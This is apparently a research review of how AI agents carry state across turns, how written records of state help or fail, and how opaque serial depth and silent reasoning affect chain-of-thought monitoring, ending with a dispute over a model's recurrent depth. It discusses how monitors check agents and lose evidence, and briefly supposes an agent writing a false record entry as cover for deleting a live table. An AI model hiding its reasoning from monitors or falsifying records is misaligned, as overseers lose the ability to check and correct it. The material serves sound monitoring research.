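In Qwen3-8B, copying the activations at the history tokens after the lock's initial value restored up to 57% of the difference for the command to move the file, but at most 19% for the answer to the question. Copying the activations at the question itself restored up to 72% of the difference for the answer. The model therefore seems to work out much of its answer when someone asks, which supports the earlier worry about copying a run and questioning the copy.

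### Models that depend on their old reasoning

The finding that old reasoning adds little does not hold for every model. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) deleted the reasoning from earlier turns in a standard multi-turn test of tool use, but kept the tool calls and their results. For five of eight open models, including Qwen3-8B, the success rate changed by about three points or less. But it fell from 51.8% to 0.5% for Baichuan-M2-32B and from 19.2% to 2.7% for GLM-Z1-9B. Size does not explain the difference, since two other models with 32 billion parameters hardly changed.

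The deleted text probably contained few facts that Baichuan needed, because all the tool results were still in the prompt. In one example, the model made a single call and then stopped. Li and colleagues suggest that old reasoning helps some models continue a line of work that they cannot easily resume without it. It is also possible that these models were trained with their earlier reasoning in the prompt and perform poorly when it is missing. Deleting the reasoning can make a model use more calls even when its success rate doesn't change. In one task, Qwen3-8B finished with 6 calls when it had its old reasoning and 410 when it did not.

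The format of the history can also make a model depend on its earlier reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi gave a plain-text form of the lock task to the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has no chat training. Keeping earlier reasoning in the history cut the model's violation rate from 32.4% to 18.9%. When the history contained only commands, the model mostly stopped reasoning, presumably because it was continuing the pattern. The earlier reasoning served mainly as an example to imitate here.

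Other results are mixed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's results by roughly 3% to 5% on the same family of tool-use tasks where Li and colleagues found no gain. The reason for the disagreement is unclear. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to alternate between reasoning and using tools, reports better results on all seven of its benchmarks when the model kept its earlier reasoning. The Chinese company MiniMax carries all reasoning forward in its agents, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports particularly large gains on long search and software tasks but gives no figures. But *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning lowered average scores on three of four conversational tasks.

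Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* that an agent needs its old reasoning until the conclusions in it are recorded somewhere else, which could explain some of this variation. In an office task that they froze partway through, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.872 with either all its reasoning or only the latest piece, 0.760 with all but the latest piece, and 0.675 with none. Once the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, clearing the reasoning did not change the score, though the model then wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning.

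These experiments are small and use only a few saved situations. Deleting everything gave 0.675 the first time it was measured and 0.815 the second. The explanation still fits the lock task, where the agent always had the complete list of events and could rebuild any conclusion it lost. An agent may not be able to do this if its harness has summarised or removed old tool output.

### Reasoning tokens as working state

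*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment in which a person solves a problem on a whiteboard while their memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each ten-second interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. Anything they need to remember for the next interval must be on the board. For a language model, the text is the board and each run of the model is one interval.

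On this view, reasoning tokens hold the state of a calculation and carry it from one run of the model to the next. This is compatible with the title *Computation, Not Memory*, because the two claims concern different timescales. Within a turn, the model writes the state down in order to work it out. While it is reasoning about beta.log, for example, "toggled twice so far" is memory, because the next tokens build on it. After giving the command, the Qwen models, at least in short episodes, can mostly do without the stored state because they can count again on the next turn.

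Levy and colleagues also argue that text can carry a calculation without explaining it. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the previous ones. To get the sixth, the program needs the first five, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program writes down only the results, so a reader sees 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but not the multiplications that produced them. A different method could produce the same list. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would still work, but anyone who read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 as the actual results would be wrong. Similarly, a model's written reasoning may leave out steps, and the model may use words differently from the way we do.

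The lock experiments support the first of these warnings. Reversing the statements about a lock almost never changed the command, so some sentences that look like reasons had little influence by that point. There is less evidence that the model uses a private code, though the swaps can't rule one out, because any code would be copied along with the transplanted reasoning. In the grid world, however, the researchers wrote the added sentence themselves in plain English, and the model usually acted on its ordinary meaning.

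A monitor can also work without a full explanation. Someone who knows the Catalan formula can check that the sixth number is 42 without knowing how the program computed it. Similarly, if an agent writes that beta.log is unlocked and that it will therefore move the file, a monitor can check the lock and the plan even if the text omits most of what happened inside the model. Levy and colleagues leave open whether the same words can ever serve as both an efficient state and a faithful explanation.

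### Consequences for a monitor

Mouseli and Moayedi did not test a monitor, and they used only one task with four files, episodes of at most sixteen turns, and small models from a single developer. In this narrow setting, the reasoning an agent writes just before a command is strong evidence about why it gave the command, because replacing the reasoning changed the command, while replacing the history and keeping the reasoning rarely did. A monitor should pay most attention to what the agent concludes it will do, since the facts it lists can disagree with the plan that follows.

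The monitor can also check the reasoning against the events. In all 21 cases where Qwen3-8B reasoned and still moved a newly locked file, it had first written that the file was unlocked. A program that replayed the toggles could have caught the mistake before the command ran. Without the reasoning, the monitor could still have blocked the command, but it could not have distinguished a mistake from disobedience.

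Older notes are much weaker evidence of what an agent currently believes. A note from step 12 that customers_tmp is a temporary copy shows what the migration agent believed then. If the agent deletes the database at step 400 without writing anything new, the monitor cannot tell from that note whether the agent registered the engineer's change. The monitor needs to find every later event that affects the note, and it should treat an irreversible command issued without fresh reasoning as unexplained.

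Reasoning also has to be saved when the model writes it. Qwen3-8B was very safe when it reasoned at every turn and kept only its commands, but an investigator who later opened its final prompt would see only commands and results, just as with an agent that never reasoned. Of the four providers whose policies Li and colleagues compare in their deletion study, only DeepSeek returns the full reasoning as plain text, and it advises customers to discard it. The other three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and only the companies themselves can keep a complete log of their models' reasoning.

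## Whether keeping the state in a written record helps

An agent's reasoning may no longer be in its prompt by the next turn, and a note that stays there can become false without any sign that it has. Developers deal with both problems by having the agent system keep a written record of the state and update it as events arrive.

### The update cycle

Suppose the migration agent's record lists customers_tmp as a temporary copy to delete at the end. If the engineer then points the website at that copy, a well-kept record changes as follows.

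1. Observe: the agent receives the tool output that shows the engineer's change.
2. Update: the system adds an entry that the website uses customers_tmp.
3. Remove what is outdated: the system deletes the entry about a temporary copy.
4. Plan from the record: the agent chooses its next command from the current entries, so the deletion drops out of its plan.
5. Check against the environment: before an irreversible command, the agent looks up the website's actual settings and corrects the record if they differ.

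Without the removal step, the record is just a pile of notes. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, prove how badly a memory can do if it keeps a few old messages without regard to their order. Suppose an administrator grants a service access to a database, then withdraws and restores it many times in similarly worded messages, m messages in all. Only the last one matters. If the memory keeps b messages, the chance that it has kept either of the last two is at most 2b/(m − 1). If it has kept neither, nobody can tell the real history from one with the last two messages swapped, and any answer is wrong for one of the two. The average error is therefore at least

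½ × (1 − 2b/(m − 1)) = ½ − b/(m − 1)

With 65 messages and room for two, that is 47%. A system that keeps only the current entry for each item avoids this error. Its record grows with the number of items rather than the length of the history.

Some systems check an update before it takes effect. In *Beyond Memory*, the agent drafts a new version of its record, and a separate model call checks the draft for entries that contradict each other or the evidence. The agent then revises the draft and commits it. Each entry includes its source and a confidence level, and the record lists what the agent still has to find out and what it has to change.

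### Files against a compressed history

*InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a list of 80 academic papers to read, summarise and score for relevance. Its system keeps plans, results and progress markers in files. It builds each prompt from a snapshot of those files and the last ten actions, so the prompt doesn't keep growing. The comparison runs used the same models but replaced the file-based state with a compressed version of the history.

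Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash covered all 80 papers in every run with files, but averaged 27.7 and 21.1 papers, respectively, with the compressed history. The small open model gpt-oss-20b averaged 67.1 papers with files and 3.2 without them, although its worst run with files covered only 15.

These differences are very large, but a paper counted as covered if its summary contained at least one statement based on its content, so the scores measure persistence more than quality. The state was also easy to maintain, because a paper stays "read" once an agent has read it, whereas the entry for customers_tmp has to change. The comparison also does not show how the agents would have done with their full, uncompressed history.

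Access to files alone is not enough. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write files too, but it averaged 29.1 papers with the same Claude model. Yu and colleagues note that commercial agents may stop early to save time or money.

### When a record beats the full log

Guo and Guo compared a state record with the full history on a task where facts keep changing. A log lists events that grant, withdraw or restore a service's right to write to a data store. Some grants expire, and a junior office cannot override a senior one. After up to 1,024 events, a model must decide whether a service may write now. Each log has a counterpart that differs only in the order or one detail of the deciding events, which reverses the correct answer.

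To build the record, the open model Qwen2.5-14B turned each log line into a structured update without seeing the other lines. Ordinary code then applied the updates according to the access rules. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on approvals and its accuracy on refusals, where 0.5 is chance. The models could reason in writing when they read the log.

| Model answering | Events | From the full log | From the record |
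|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 256 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 256 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| QwQ-32B | 256 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

How much the record helps depends on the model that reads it. Before running the stronger models, Guo and Guo set a lead of 0.10 as the threshold for a clear advantage. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters passed that threshold at 256 events or fewer, but gpt-oss-120b reached about that lead only at 1,024 events, with 0.12 in one run and 0.09 in another. On a second task, about whether shipments may leave a dock, the same model was almost perfect on 256 events without the record, but on 1,024 events it scored 0.72 without the record and 1.00 with it.

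Guo and Guo used synthetic logs and did not test the leading closed models, which may handle much longer logs. Still, the models they did test misread logs of 1,024 events, even though these took up fewer than 30,000 tokens, well within the models' context limits.

A written record of the state may help less if the old history stays in the prompt with it. At 256 events, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.85 when given only the correct state and 0.67 when given both the state and the log. This matters for agents like Codex, which resend the whole conversation at every step.

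Selecting the right lines from the log can work as well as keeping a record. When the system selected every line that could affect the queried service, about three per question, the smaller models were about as accurate at 256 events as they were with the record. This method requires a stored log, a specific question and knowledge of which kinds of event matter. For the migration agent, the hard part is recognising that it should ask about customers_tmp at all.

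Building the record used about 117,000 tokens for 256 events. Reading the log once used about 7,000, while reading the record used 740. The record therefore saves tokens overall after 117,000 / (7,000 − 740), or about 19 questions, and after about two if the system can reuse the fixed part of its prompts. An agent that consults its state at each of several hundred steps far exceeds both numbers.

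### When the update goes wrong

Language models turned out to be poor at updating the record. Guo and Guo tried several ways to divide the work between Qwen2.5-14B and ordinary code. In each case, the same model answered the questions after 256 events.

| How the system keeps the record | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites a free-text ledger every 16 events | 0.50 |
| The model applies structured updates to a table | 0.59 |
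| The model fills in new values, and code prevents deletions | 0.70 |
| Code applies the structured updates | 0.80 |
| A program supplies the correct state | 0.83 |

The model turned 35,743 of 35,744 lines into correct updates but failed to maintain the ledger. Only 8 of the 80 final ledgers mentioned the service and data store in question, even though the ledgers used just 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. The model had dropped entries it considered inactive and never restored them. A migration agent could easily do the same with customers_tmp once it had finished copying the data. With phi-4, the first three methods scored between 0.53 and 0.61, and code scored 0.84. Models' difficulty maintaining records may partly explain why agents' records got worse in Song and Cai's larger puzzles, since a model updated those records too.

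Code applies a rule consistently even when the rule is wrong. Guo and Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write the update rule from the policy text and a description of the update format. Its program gave the wrong answer on 257 of 2,000 new histories. All the errors came from one gap in the description, which did not specify whether reconfirming a withdrawn grant restores it. Changing only how the program handled that case made it correct on all 2,000.

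Checking updates to the record seems to matter about as much as having one. *Beyond Memory* tested this by removing only the consistency check from its system. The table shows success rates on LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks that agents carry out with tools.

| Model | Full history | Record without the check | Record with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 44.6% | 56.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% |
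| GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 62.7% | 70.9% |

Without the check, the record barely helped here. An unchecked record did help on household tasks, where Qwen3.7-Plus scored 62.7% with the full history, 73.9% with an unchecked record and 88.8% with a checked one. However, on a benchmark of diagnosing software failures, the complete system used 5.06 times as many tokens as an agent that only read its history.

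A false entry can do more damage than a passing misreading because every later step starts from it. Yu and colleagues warn that if one of their agents writes something false to a file and no check catches it, other agents may build on it.

### What nobody thought to list

A record can be accurate and still omit a fact the agent needs. Suppose the migration record has columns for each table's name, the number of rows copied and whether to delete the table at the end. The engineer's change doesn't fit any of these columns, so the agent can keep them all up to date and still delete the website's data.

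This problem doesn't arise in Guo and Guo's tests, because every event that matters fits a category they had defined. Guo and Guo acknowledge that their system would drop an event outside those categories. That is dangerous in real work because unexpected events are often the important ones.

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) show in *State Design Matters* that the benefit of a written record depends heavily on whether a short description can capture the state. They tested open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, replacing the full history in the prompt with a summary that the model updated each turn. The target length was at most 25 tokens. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a player needs to know only the positions of the disks, nearly every model improved. Results were mixed in a game about carrying a message past an enemy. One model's summary noted that a scientist, a ship and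 a robot were nearby but left out their distances, which the model needed to choose a move.

Developers can reduce the risk by archiving the full log and adding a free-text field for anything unusual. An overseer should also be careful about drawing conclusions from a missing entry. If the record has no field for listing the programs that use a table, the overseer can't tell from it whether the agent noticed the engineer's change.

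### Reminders at the right moment

An accurate entry helps only if it affects what the agent does. In the file-lock experiment, nearly a third of Qwen3-8B's attempts were on locked files, even when its prompt contained a correct table of the locks. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *behavioral state decay* for information that is still available but no longer guides the agent's actions.

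The proposed remedy is a second model that monitors the agent. At each step, it saves new facts and failed attempts to a memory bank and deletes outdated entries. It then either adds a short reminder to the agent's next prompt or does nothing. In one simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold status, but the database listed the customer as an ordinary member. The agent working alone paid compensation based on the claim, while the agent with the memory system received a reminder to rely on the verified record.

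Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39 of 85 command-line tasks instead of 32 when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders, and its success rate on 278 customer-service tasks rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. When Opus 4.6 was also the agent, its command-line total rose by only two tasks, and its customer-service success rate rose from 66.2% to 68.7%. Part of Sonnet's larger gain may come from having a stronger model advise it.

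A comparison of variants on the customer-service tasks supports this suspicion.

| What Sonnet 4.5 received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders when the second model judged them useful | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| Reminders from a model with no memory bank | 60.8% |

On average, reminders without a memory bank did almost as well as the full system, with a difference of about one task in 278. But results varied widely between domains. On airline tasks, reminders without the bank lowered success from 68% to 62%, while the full system raised it to 78%. On telecom tasks, the version without the bank did better. Wu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that timely reminders help, but weaker evidence that the stored record is the reason.

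Even an agent with an accurate record can get stuck. The system in *Beyond Memory* detects this problem, called Belief Trapping, by checking whether items on the agent's list stay unresolved while the agent makes no progress or keeps returning to the same situation. On the software-failure benchmark, it detected Belief Trapping in 74% of Kimi-K3's runs and 53% of GLM-5.3's. Instructions tailored to how the agent was stuck worked better than a general instruction to recover.

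### Records that are private, and from whom

Some tasks require a record that the user cannot see. An agent hosting Hangman, for example, has to choose a word, keep it secret and answer every guess consistently. Baldelli and colleagues proved that an agent cannot guarantee both secrecy and consistency if it sees only the public conversation.

To test this, they let an agent host four turns of the game and then copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the guesses so far, and one was the word the agent had revealed in the first copy. An agent passed if it confirmed that word and rejected the other four.

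Four open models without private memory passed in 2% to 12% of games. Commercial-style memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from the conversation, did no better (0% to 14%) because nobody had stated the word in the conversation. When the agent system made the model rewrite a private text block after every reply, the pass rate rose to between 76% and 100%. When the model could decide for itself when to update the block, the pass rate was only 12% to 78%, which is another reason not to leave record-keeping to the model's judgement.

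An agent playing Hangman needs to hide its record of the word from the user, but not from an overseer. The company running the game can open the text block and check every answer against the word without affecting play. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that private memory makes an agent harder to examine unless someone sets up monitoring. The overseer also needs a saved copy of each version of the record, because overwriting an entry erases what it contained when the agent acted.

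An encrypted record, such as the one Codex keeps after compaction, does hide the state from the company using the agent.

### Four combinations of record and action

Suppose the migration is finished and the clean-up is due. The website depends on customers_tmp, and an overseer can read the agent's record.

| Entry for customers_tmp | What the agent does | What the overseer learns after checking the website |
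|---|---|---|
| Right: the website uses it | Follows the entry and keeps the table | The entry, the action and the facts agree. The agent may still have had another reason for keeping the table. |
| Right: the website uses it | Goes against the entry and deletes the table | The agent had the fact available. It overlooked the entry, reasoned badly or disregarded it. |
| Wrong: temporary copy, delete at end | Follows the entry and deletes the table | The false entry probably led to the deletion, so the update step needs investigation. |
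| Wrong: temporary copy, delete at end | Goes against the entry and keeps the table | The website survives, but the agent either used information outside the record or forgot to clean up. |

An overseer who sees only the record and the commands can check whether they match, but not whether the record is true. If the record wrongly lists a live table as temporary, deleting that table looks like good practice. The overseer can detect the error only by checking the website's settings, and has to do so before the deletion. An agent that tries to delete a table its own record lists as live is easier to catch, because a program can compare the command with the record and hold the command.

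An overseer cannot learn the agent's motives from the record either. An agent that deletes a table its record lists as live may have been careless or may have wanted to take the website down. A false entry usually points to a mistake, but an agent that wanted to delete the table could have written the entry as cover. The overseer would need the reasoning behind the entry or evidence from inside the model to tell these cases apart.

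Developers can measure how much of an agent's poor performance comes from wrong entries by supplying correct ones. Wong and colleagues did this for the Tower of Hanoi, replacing the model's own summary with the exact position of the disks. On a scale where 1 means solving the puzzle, DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with its full history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the correct one. Correcting the summary therefore raised the score by 0.08 but left it 0.43 short of solving the puzzle. The smallest model they tested this way, LLaVA-Phi3, fell from 0.16 with its own summary to zero with the correct one.

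## How much a model can track without writing

An agent that keeps no record and writes no reasoning has to work out the current state in its activations every time it chooses a command. Korbak and colleagues expect hard tasks to force an agent to think in text, but the more state it can work out in its activations, the fewer tasks will require this.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose three cups labelled A, B and C stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time, eight times. The obvious way to track their order is to apply one swap after another. A transformer that did this would need a new layer for every swap, because each swap acts on the result of the one before, and results pass only from lower layers to higher ones. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so it could track at most 34 swaps this way, even if each took only one layer.

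A quicker method uses the fact that two swaps in a row have a combined effect that doesn't depend on where the cups start. Swapping the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, moves the leftmost cup to the right-hand end and the other two one place to the left. A model can work out the combined effects of swaps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 at the same time, because no pair depends on another pair's result. It can then combine neighbouring results in the same way.

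| Round | What the model has, in order |
|---|---|
| Start | left–middle, middle–right, left–right, left–middle, middle–right, left–middle, middle–right, left–right |
| 1 | shift left, shift left, shift right, shift left |
| 2 | shift right, no change |
| 3 | shift right |

In a ring of three, shifting the cups left twice is the same as shifting them right once, so the final order is C, A, B. Applying the eight swaps one by one gives the same answer.

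Each round halves the number of results left to combine, so n swaps need ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds, and a million take 20. At one round per layer, 34 layers would be enough for about 17 billion swaps, far more than fit in any prompt. A fixed number of layers limits how much a model can track without writing, but on problems like this the limit is very high if the model has learned to combine updates in pairs.

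However, the model must represent the combined effect of two updates before it has computed the state they apply to. This is easy for three cups, which can be rearranged in only six ways. It is harder when an update's effect depends on the state. Suppose one script in the migration renames customers_tmp only if the backup has finished, and another deletes the backup only if the renaming worked. To combine many such scripts in advance, a model may have to store the outcome for every possible starting state, and ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 starting states.

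File locks are easier to track than cups, because a model only has to compute whether the number of toggles is odd or even. Li and colleagues explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a fixed number of layers can in theory do this for any number of toggles. A similar counting shortcut exists for three cups. Many other tasks reduce to tracking five or more objects, and theorists believe that the number of layers needed for this grows with the logarithm of the number of moves.

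### Which methods models learn

A transformer could, in principle, combine updates in pairs. To find out whether any do, Li and colleagues trained small models, most with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement without writing out any working.

The team considered four methods: applying one move at a time, using a counting shortcut that handles all the moves at once, combining moves in pairs, and mixing counting with pairing. Each would leave a different trace in the activations. If a model applied one move per layer, for instance, a probe at layer 5 should find the correct order only for the first few moves. If it combined moves in pairs, the stretch of moves it has handled should double with each layer.

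Some models showed the doubling pattern. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps so far was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then narrowed down the rest by combining moves in pairs. The team found no evidence that any model tracked the order one move at a time, or that any relied on the counting shortcut alone, even for three objects, where the shortcut would have been enough.

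Which method a model learned could depend on just the order of its training examples. Models using either method were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. Models that used only pairwise combination generally coped better with the longer sequences, where a model using the mixed method could still be right about odd and even but get the order wrong.

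Testing such a model on short sequences would not warn a developer of this collapse. But these were small models trained on a single puzzle a million times, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow a situation described in words.

### Ten updates in plain English

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested ordinary language models on such descriptions, with and without an instruction to reason in writing. In one task, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they swap what they hold up to ten times. In another, switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, across 50 sequences.

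| Task | Written reasoning | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 5 updates | 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping objects | No | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Swapping objects | Yes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Lights | No | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Lights | Yes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Without reasoning, the model did no better than chance among the three possible answers by the third swap. It stayed accurate much longer on the lights task, only partly because that task has just two possible answers. Each switch sets a light on or off regardless of its previous state, so the answer depends only on the last press that affected the room. The model needs to find only that line in the prompt, whereas in the swap task every earlier move may matter.

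Many facts in an agent's work are like the lights. When the engineer points the website at customers_tmp, that event alone determines the table's status, so the agent doesn't need the earlier history. An agent could therefore be very bad at tracking shuffles silently and still work out most of what it needs without writing.

GPT-4o answered every ten-swap question correctly, whether or not the researchers told it to reason. But its answers grew longer with the number of swaps in both conditions (the correlation was 0.85 without the instruction and 0.91 with it), so it was probably writing out its working even when it wasn't told to. A test of silent tracking therefore has to stop the model from writing out its working, because leaving out the instruction is not enough. All the models here are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

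### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a rough way to measure how much a model can do between written words, because the amount of computation in a layer varies widely between designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the whole computation into simple operations on at most two numbers. The depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding n numbers has a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, because pairs can be added at the same time. A unit that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and sets a negative sum to zero has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

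*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest such chain that does not pass through anything a person can read. For an ordinary model that reasons in text, the count restarts at every token. A longer chain of thought therefore adds almost nothing to opaque serial depth, even if the model does much more computation in total.

Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest way of computing the same function with a reasonable number of operations. Nobody can find that for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 4B reading T tokens, the bound is

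6,036 + 10 × log₂ T

which comes to 6,206 at the longest prompt the model accepts. Doubling the length of the prompt adds only 10.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, propose a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). A model's output counts as a readable point only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. The rule also bars developers from adding tokens that have no human meaning or retraining the model to treat its tokens as a code for something else. If a model reasons in invented symbols, they would not count as readable, even though the model writes them out one at a time.

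Ordinary training doesn't change a model's depth by this measure, even if it turns the model's reasoning into gibberish. This is deliberate, so that developers can calculate the depth before training, but it means that a low depth doesn't guarantee legible text.

Sheffield and colleagues work through Gemma 3 1B as an example. Of its 26 layers, 22 look back over at most 512 tokens. In each of these, the attention step contributes a depth of 45 and the step that updates each token separately contributes 28, which makes 73. The other four layers look back over the full 32,768 tokens and come to 79 each, because summing over 64 times as many tokens takes six more rounds of pairwise addition. Choosing the next token adds 32. The total is

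22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model. Sheffield and colleagues get a lower figure because they count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, which can combine several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' operations. Redwood's definition of what is readable does not make the model any shallower. Figures are worth comparing only if they follow the same counting rules.

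By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If past trends in computing power and model design continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

Depth also doesn't measure how much each operation contributes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, gets a large part of its depth from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers, twice in each of 61 layers. The routine uses nothing the model has learned and can't carry out any meaningful reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

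### Designs that carry activations forward

Scaling up an ordinary transformer raises its depth slowly. A change of design can raise it at once, as the table shows.

| Design | Longest computation without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that reasons in text | One pass through the model, however long the text |
| Looped transformer that repeats its layers k times per token | k passes |
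| Model that feeds its final activations back in as input for n steps | n passes |
| Model that saves activations and reads them back in later sessions | No fixed limit |

COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, feeds its final activations back in as input. With a thousand such steps, a model the size of Gemma 3 1B would have a depth of nearly two million, more than a hundred times that of the deepest open model. It could apply a thousand updates one after another, without having to combine them in pairs and without producing any text. State-dependent updates, such as the two migration scripts, would also be much easier to track without writing.

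Some designs with unreadable steps turn out to be less opaque. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on the current draft and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the words the model is considering. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that the model's depth is 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between rounds, or 28.6 times the depth of the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

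To see which figure was fairer, the team removed most of the information from the blends, keeping only words to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. More than 85% of the remaining words were the same as, or close in meaning to, words at or near that place in the final text. The lists of numbers seem to hold mostly guesses about wording. A monitor reading the model's output also did about as well as with Gemma 4, although this is partly because long answers take several blocks, and the model reads each finished block as ordinary text when it writes the next.

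In one case that came closer to hidden state, the researchers asked for a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers and only then replaced it. The final text doesn't contain that digit, but someone who had saved the drafts could find it there. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as much more reinforcement learning, could make the intermediate states of future models harder to read.

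### What models can do in silence

A model's depth limits how much work it can do without writing, but tests are needed to find out how much of that depth it uses. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the time horizon of models that have to answer without reasoning in text. On 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The time horizon of frontier models under this restriction had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

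GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was far ahead of that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its horizon on the same tests is probably 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, rising from three minutes to that range should have taken two to four years. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because few of the test questions are hard enough for Astra to get wrong.

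UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports similar findings. Without writing out its working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models.

What a monitor loses when the working disappears is the subject of *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from OpenAI. In some of them, the researchers change the prompt in a way that affects the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect the influence. In others, it has to work out how the model reached its answer, or whether it cheated on a task that it could not complete honestly. The score multiplies two rates:

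score = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* makes the same comparison and warns that the advantage may not last as training changes or models scale further. So if a model needs fewer words to solve the same problem, its monitor will probably have less evidence to work with, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

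### The dispute over Astra

In the week of Astra's release, the technology site The Information reported that the model uses *recurrent depth*, in which a model loops its internal computation back through itself before writing the next word. According to Fortune (2026), the method is attractive because it lowers costs by using less computing power for each prompt. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then the chief scientist of Redwood Research, found it extremely concerning that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Tech Brew quotes his warning that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

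Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, which dates from 2023. On this account, Astra does not come close to reasoning for a thousand steps in its activations. Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", in which other companies copy a design that OpenAI isn't using. TNW (2026) points out that the two camps had been on the same side a year earlier, when Pachocki and researchers from Redwood helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to protect readable reasoning.

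Greenblatt and Pachocki may both be right, because Greenblatt was talking about what Astra can do and Pachocki about how it is built. Pachocki's figure rules out the most alarming designs, provided it covers a whole answer rather than a single token. Sheffield and colleagues note that some looped designs share stored activations between loops, and their depth grows with every token. A modest depth per token would not be reassuring for such a model.

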